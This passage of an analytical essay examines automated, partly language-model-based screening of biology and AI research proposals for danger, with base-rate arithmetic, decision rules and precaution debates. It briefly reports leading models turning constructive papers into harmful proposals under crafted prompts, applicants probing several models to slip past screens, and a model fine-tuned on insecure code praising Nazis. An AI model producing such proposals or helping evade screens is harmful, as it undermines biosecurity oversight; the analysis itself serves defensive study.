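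RAND also plans to automate part of the review of AI tools for biology, such as programs that design proteins or predict how viruses will mutate. An earlier index rated 57 leading tools, 13 of them red for high concern and 15 amber for individual follow-up. Under the plan in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, software will search the web for new tools, and a language model will read their technical descriptions and make a preliminary estimate of risk. Experts will then assess the tools that look most worrying. The model only helps to decide which tools the experts look at first, so its mistakes matter less than if it made the final assessment.

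In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (2026), Sharma, Singh and colleagues tried an automated screen on finished papers. They collected 52,713 papers from bioRxiv, a website where biologists post work before peer review, and kept the 2,361 that contained certain keywords, such as the names of dangerous germs. GPT-4.1 read the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent and scored them from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. It flagged the 232 papers that averaged 3 or higher over three runs on at least one criterion.

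Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the flagged papers are dangerous, and they haven't had experts check the flags on a large scale. The model's scores also varied between runs. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, none of the 17 criteria reached 0.80, the usual standard for reliable conclusions. A second model gave the same 1,000 papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so a threshold chosen for one model could be useless for the other.

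Keyword filters are consistent, but their results depend heavily on how strict they are. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) describes a filter for removing risky papers from training data. The filter's three settings removed 0.46, 20.87 and 70.40 per cent of a collection of coronavirus papers.

*EthicAlly* (2025) presents a prototype for the social sciences and humanities in which Claude Sonnet 4 reviews a proposal against established codes of research ethics. It tells researchers to consult their ethics committee as well.

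### Two trials with funding proposals

Two funders have tested automated screens on real grant proposals. The Indian trial tested whether proposals fitted a funding call, and the Spanish one tested whether they were good enough to deserve a full review. Neither trial screened for danger, but both are useful evidence about how such screens fail.

In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) compared two screening methods on 959 proposals to an Indian national programme. A committee had selected 323 of them for expert review. A language model that read each proposal's objectives excluded 175 of those 323, or 54 per cent, while a simple method based on keywords chosen by people excluded only 68. The language model agreed with the committee on 72 per cent of all proposals, but rejecting every proposal would have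 achieved 66 per cent agreement.

Nagarajappa and colleagues added rules that excluded any proposal containing certain phrases, and they were not trying to find the best available model, so a different model or prompt might do much better. Nagarajappa and colleagues consider wrongful exclusion the worse mistake, because experts never see the excluded proposals but can still reject weak ones that get through. For a danger screen, the worse mistake is usually to approve a dangerous project. A funder would therefore need to reconsider which errors to avoid before using a screen built to find good proposals to find dangerous ones.

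The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona used three language models trained on past proposals and their review scores. The system recommended removing a proposal only if all three models put it in the lowest class (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, 2024). Two human reviewers then looked at it, and if either had a reasonable doubt, the proposal returned to the competition.

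In 2022 the foundation ran this system alongside its normal selection process. The models flagged 116 of 546 proposals for removal, and the reviewers restored 30 of them. But one proposal that the models flagged and both reviewers rejected won funding in the normal process. The reviewers also rejected another eventual winner, which the models had not flagged. Both projects were very different from those that usually succeed.

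The foundation then put the system into use in 2023. The models flagged 98 of 493 proposals, and the reviewers restored 35 and removed 63. Nobody can know how many of those 63 would have won, because they never had a full review. A danger screen has the same problem, since nobody finds out whether a refused experiment would have been harmless. The operator should therefore test a screen before letting it affect decisions, as the foundation did, and afterwards have experts examine a random sample of its verdicts.

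### Twenty dangerous proposals in 20,000

Suppose a funder receives 20,000 proposals, of which 20 are dangerous. Its screen has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, which would be impressive for such a difficult judgement. The screen flags 18 of the dangerous proposals and misses two. It also flags 5 per cent of the 19,980 harmless ones, which is 999 false alarms. Just under 2 per cent of the 1,017 flagged proposals are therefore dangerous.

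Writing b for the base rate, the share of flags that are right is

(sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)).

Improving the screen's sensitivity would hardly help. Even if it caught all 20 dangerous proposals, it would still raise 999 false alarms, so about 98 per cent of its flags would be wrong. For half of the flags to be right, a screen that catches 18 of the 20 could raise only 18 false alarms among the 19,980 harmless proposals, which requires a specificity of about 99.9 per cent.

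| Specificity | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 999 | 1.8% |
| 99% | 200 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 20 | 47% |
| 99.99% | 2 | 90% |

(Sensitivity is 90 per cent throughout.)

A screen with 95 per cent specificity would be far too inaccurate to decide by itself which proposals to refuse, because it would refuse 999 harmless projects to stop 18 dangerous ones. But it could still be a good way to choose which proposals experts check. If each check takes an expert two hours, checking all 20,000 proposals would take about 20 years of full-time work, while checking the 1,017 flagged ones would take about one year. The two dangerous proposals that the screen missed would still go ahead.

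The funder could also put the flagged proposals through a second automated screen. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first screen's, it would flag about 16 of the 18 dangerous proposals and 50 of the 999 harmless ones, so about a quarter of the proposals still flagged would be dangerous. But two language models reading the same text will probably make many of the same mistakes. A second screen that inspected the code or ran a small experiment would add more information than one that only reread the proposal.

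Human checks can deteriorate too. The reviewers at "la Caixa" worried that knowing a model had rejected a proposal might sway them to reject it as well. In a danger screen, reviewers would see about 55 false alarms for every real danger and might start dismissing flags out of habit. Airports address a similar problem by adding images of fake weapons to baggage scans to see whether staff notice them. A funder could likewise test its reviewers with invented dangerous proposals.

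### How rare is dangerous research?

Researchers have measured a base rate close to the one in this example. Godbold and colleagues found 20,099 biomedical papers with "gain of function" in the title or abstract. They concluded that only 15, or about one in 1,340, reported experiments that met the criteria for dangerous gain of function. Most of the others concerned mutations in human genes and had nothing to do with microbes.

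This figure applies only to papers that use the phrase, and most dangerous experiments apparently don't. The team also collected 62 papers in which researchers moved a gene linked to disease into another microbe, giving that microbe a harmful function or the ability to stick to cells. Only 12 of them mentioned gain of function in the title or abstract. None of the microbes in the 15 dangerous papers was on the government's list of especially dangerous agents, so a search for the names on that list could have missed all 15 papers.

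Nobody has a comparable figure for AI proposals. The figure would depend on the definition of danger, since almost every proposal is dangerous if anything that advances general capability counts. Even under a narrower definition, the rate could vary widely between types of work. Among the 57 biological AI tools in RAND's earlier index, 13 were rated red. A screen for red tools with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity would flag about 12 of these and two of the others, so roughly 84 per cent of its flags would be correct.

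The same screen can therefore be nearly useless on one set of proposals and very good on another. A funder could limit it to research where danger is relatively common, such as experiments that give AI agents access to outside computers. But the screen would then miss any danger in work that looks routine, such as the student's plan to fine-tune a model on programming examples.

A specificity of 99.9 per cent may also be easier to reach if many proposals are obviously harmless. About 73 per cent of the papers in the gain-of-function study mentioned human genes but no microbe. If a screen could easily and correctly approve the same share of the 20,000 proposals, it would need a specificity of about 99.7 per cent on the rest to reach 99.9 per cent overall. AI research probably has fewer easy cases, because most proposals involve training or running a model whose behaviour somebody would have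 to predict.

### When to refuse and when to refer

No checker of programs can always be right without sometimes abstaining, and a screener of proposals should also be willing to abstain. Decision theory gives a rule for when to do so. Let p be the probability that a project causes harm, H the size of that harm, and B the benefit that society would lose if the project didn't go ahead. If the screener has to decide immediately, they should refuse when

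p × H > B.

Suppose the average proposal is worth $1 million to society and each dangerous one would cause $100 million of damage. A flagged proposal has a 1.8 per cent chance of being dangerous, so its expected harm is about $1.8 million, which is more than the $1 million benefit. The screener should therefore refuse it, even though about 98 per cent of refused proposals would be harmless. Two of the 18,983 unflagged proposals are dangerous, so the expected harm of an unflagged proposal is only about $10,500, and the screener should approve it.

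Referring a proposal to an expert is better than deciding immediately if the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the check costs. Suppose that an expert can find out for $20,000 whether a proposal is dangerous. Without the check, the screener would refuse every flagged proposal. The check has a 98 per cent chance of recovering a $1 million benefit, so it is worth about $980,000. For a proposal that the screen didn't flag, the check could prevent about $10,500 of expected harm, which is less than it costs. The screener should therefore refer the flagged proposals and approve the others. A real expert would sometimes be wrong, which makes the check less valuable, but in this example its value for flagged proposals could fall a long way and still exceed $20,000.

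The rule needs probabilities, so a program that outputs "dangerous" for both a 2 per cent risk and a 60 per cent risk doesn't give the screener enough information. The rule also needs an estimate of the benefit. *A simple benefit assessment framework to support decisions on human pathogen research* (2024) proposes, for example, that research on a pathogen is less beneficial if that pathogen is unlikely to evolve naturally; a vaccine against a virus that would otherwise never exist protects few people.

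### When the size of the harm is unknown

The calculation assumed that it is known how bad the harm would be. Different assumptions about the harm lead to very different decisions, even with the same screen and the same $1 million benefit.

| Damage from a dangerous project | Expected harm if flagged | Expected harm if not flagged | Decision without a further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $180,000 | $1,050 | Approve both |
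| $100 million | $1.8 million | $10,500 | Refuse the flagged proposal |
| $10 billion | $177 million | $1.05 million | Refuse both |

In the last row, the screen no longer saves any work. Even an unflagged proposal is too risky to approve without a check, so an expert would have to examine all 20,000. A more sensitive screen could reduce the problem, but the screener would still need some idea of the possible damage to know how sensitive the screen must be.

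Averaging over the possibilities doesn't help much. Suppose a screener is 99 per cent sure that a dangerous project would cause $10 million of damage but sees a 1 per cent chance of $10 billion. The average is about $110 million, and more than 90 per cent of it comes from the unlikely case. If the screener changes that 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the average falls to about $20 million. Few people could justify choosing one of these probabilities over the other, yet flagged proposals pass only if the screener uses the lower one.

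In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a version of the precautionary principle that is stricter than the Rio Declaration's but does not demand proof of safety. He argued that people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad if they have no reliable probabilities, have little to gain by taking the risk, and face a realistic possibility of an outcome they could not accept.

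A test of AI hacking agents with an open internet connection could meet these conditions. Nobody can reliably calculate the chance of a major attack, the damage could be enormous, and the researchers could learn almost as much in a sealed environment. Precaution would favour the sealed test. Jassi Pannu, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues similarly in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) that because people are "constantly surprised" by trends in AI capability, they should try to prevent the worst cases. But the proposal she and her colleagues published in *Science* would restrict access only to a small set of new and sensitive data on pathogens and leave most biological data open.

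The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle contradict themselves, because refusing to act also carries risks. If a funder refuses a flu project that might create a dangerous virus, it may prevent the development of a vaccine that would have saved millions of people. The principle then forbids both approval and refusal. People who think it gives a clear answer are usually considering only one of the risks.

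Gardiner's version avoids some of this, since it doesn't apply when refusal could also lead to disaster. But people disagree about whether refusal could. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued in an August 2026 newspaper article that the United States needs gain-of-function research to fight future pandemics. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson challenges them to name one case in which dangerous gain-of-function research, as opposed to the ordinary kind, helped to develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine.

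*The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments* (Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale, 2023) defends the wider category of gain-of-function experiments, crediting them with helping to show that genes are made of DNA and with making synthetic insulin possible. Most of its examples don't answer Wain-Hobson. Making insulin in a bacterium, for instance, doesn't make the bacterium more dangerous. The DNA experiment is a better counterexample, because in 1944 Oswald Avery and colleagues used DNA to turn harmless pneumonia bacteria into a type that can kill mice. Much of modern medicine depends on the result, although it wasn't a drug or a vaccine, and no reviewer in 1944 could have quantified that benefit.

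Another criticism of precaution is that someone can imagine a catastrophe for almost any project. Gardiner replies that we should consider only realistic outcomes, but a reviewer in 2024 would hardly have thought it realistic that training a model on insecure code could make it praise Nazis. Precaution is therefore most useful for choosing between ways of doing a project, as in the hacking test, where the safer option has few drawbacks.

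### Too few examples to learn from

The models at "la Caixa" learned from years of proposals with known scores, but nobody has thousands of proposals known to have led to disaster. If a screen flagged all 15 of the dangerous papers that Godbold and colleagues found, we could be 95 per cent confident only that it would catch more than about 82 per cent of such papers.

Experts also disagree about which examples are dangerous. Godbold and colleagues asked three specialists, each with at least 15 years of experience, to judge 22 papers on altered viruses. They agreed that nine were dangerous and six were not, but split on the other seven. The second and third had seen the first one's opinion, which should have made agreement easier. A developer can't demonstrate a specificity of 99.9 per cent on cases like these when experts disagree on about a third of them.

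Those specialists were judging finished work, whereas a screener has to go by what researchers expect. In one of the disputed papers, the researchers moved a monkeypox gene into a related virus and apparently expected it to suppress the immune system, but it didn't. A screen trained on outcomes would classify this experiment as harmless. For advance screening, it is more useful to train on reasonable expectations, which might lead the screen to classify the experiment as dangerous.

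The shortage of examples is worst for unprecedented dangers, which have none. A screen could instead rely on written criteria, such as those RAND recommends, because people can describe a danger that has never occurred. It could also refer any proposal that is very different from earlier ones. The models at "la Caixa" tended to flag unusual projects by accident. This was a fault when the aim was to find good research, but it could be useful in a danger screen, as long as the screen refers unfamiliar proposals instead of punishing originality by refusing them.

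For some dangers, AI researchers can also produce the examples themselves. The alignment forecasters learned from small fine-tuning runs that did this, and a funder could pay for many more in sealed environments. This works for the behaviour of small models but not for real catastrophes, which nobody can safely produce.

### Applicants who write to pass

Once a screen affects who gets money, applicants will learn to word their proposals to pass it. Most of them won't be hiding anything. A researcher who hears that the word "jailbreak" causes a six-week delay will write "robustness" instead. But the same change of wording can hide a dangerous project. If rewriting cut the sensitivity in the 20,000-proposal example from 90 to 45 per cent, the screen would miss 11 dangerous proposals instead of two and still raise as many false alarms.

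Language models make it easy to rewrite a proposal. *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models, given carefully designed prompts, turned constructive papers into harmful proposals with the structure and tone of legitimate research. The models also differed systematically in how they judged such proposals. An applicant could therefore test drafts on several models and submit the one that looked safest.

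Inconsistent screens are especially easy to beat. Suppose a screen's results vary randomly between runs, and it flags a certain dangerous proposal nine times in ten. Someone who submits that proposal ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting it through at least once. The operator can prevent this by recording every submission and treating a new version of a flagged proposal as flagged until a person has checked it.

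Openness about a screen's criteria can help honest applicants, but it can also help people with bad intentions. Nagarajappa and colleagues prefer the keyword method partly because applicants and auditors can see why it rejected a proposal, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues would ideally tell applicants what to change. Both are good practice when the aim is to find good research. In a danger screen, a dishonest applicant could use an exact explanation to work out which sentence to rewrite. In *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*, a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of a plan to screen biology papers, one commenter says that specific public criteria could also point less sophisticated criminals to the most dangerous topics.

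A funder could publish the general criteria and an appeals procedure but keep the exact thresholds and test cases secret. It could also rely less on the applicant's prose. The student's description of the fine-tuning data may be misleading, but a screener who receives the dataset can test it. Random audits help too, because applicants can't avoid them by changing the wording of a proposal. If experts audited a quarter of the approved proposals, as the American biology policy allows for "no" answers, a hidden danger would have at least a one-in-four chance of reaching an expert. But in the example this would mean more than 4,700 extra checks, several times as many as the flagged proposals required.

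### Refused work that moves elsewhere

A refusal prevents harm only if nobody does the same work somewhere else. Sharma and colleagues note that researchers can avoid a strict journal by posting a paper on a site with weaker rules. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of such experiments, lists the risk that more of them might take place in laboratories with varying safety standards. Commenters in the forum discussion also feared that rejected papers would collect on one permissive site, where anyone seeking dangerous ideas could easily find them.

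This possibility changes the decision rule. The flagged proposal discussed above has an expected harm of $1.8 million and a benefit of $1 million. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that another laboratory does the work if the funder refuses. If that laboratory is equally safe, refusal prevents half of the expected harm and loses half of the benefit, so it is still the right decision but achieves only half as much. If the other laboratory is twice as likely to cause harm, refusal loses half of the benefit and leaves the expected harm at $1.8 million. Approval with strict safeguards would then be better.

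Researchers whose proposals are refused can continue elsewhere more easily in AI than in biology. A virologist would still need a secure laboratory and a supply of the virus, while the student with the fine-tuning proposal could rent a computer for an afternoon and download an open model. Refusal is more likely to stop projects that need something scarce, such as a very large number of chips or access to a company's unreleased model.

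Funders and publishers can make relocation harder by using the same standards. Sharma and colleagues suggest that if the major websites, funders and journals adopted similar screening labels, researchers would adapt to them whatever their national laws required. Wain-Hobson explains that the American policy also covers research abroad that the US government pays for. Neither measure affects a group that needs no outside money and doesn't want to publish.

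Screeners could share information to detect such groups. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which summarises a RAND report, points out that requests to different AI models and suppliers can look ambiguous separately but form a worrying pattern together. A shared record of refused proposals could reveal an applicant who tries one funder after another, or who divides a dangerous project into harmless-looking parts. Like any archive of proposals, the record would need protection from theft. One false alarm could also make other funders suspect an honest researcher, unless the operators deleted flags that experts had cleared.
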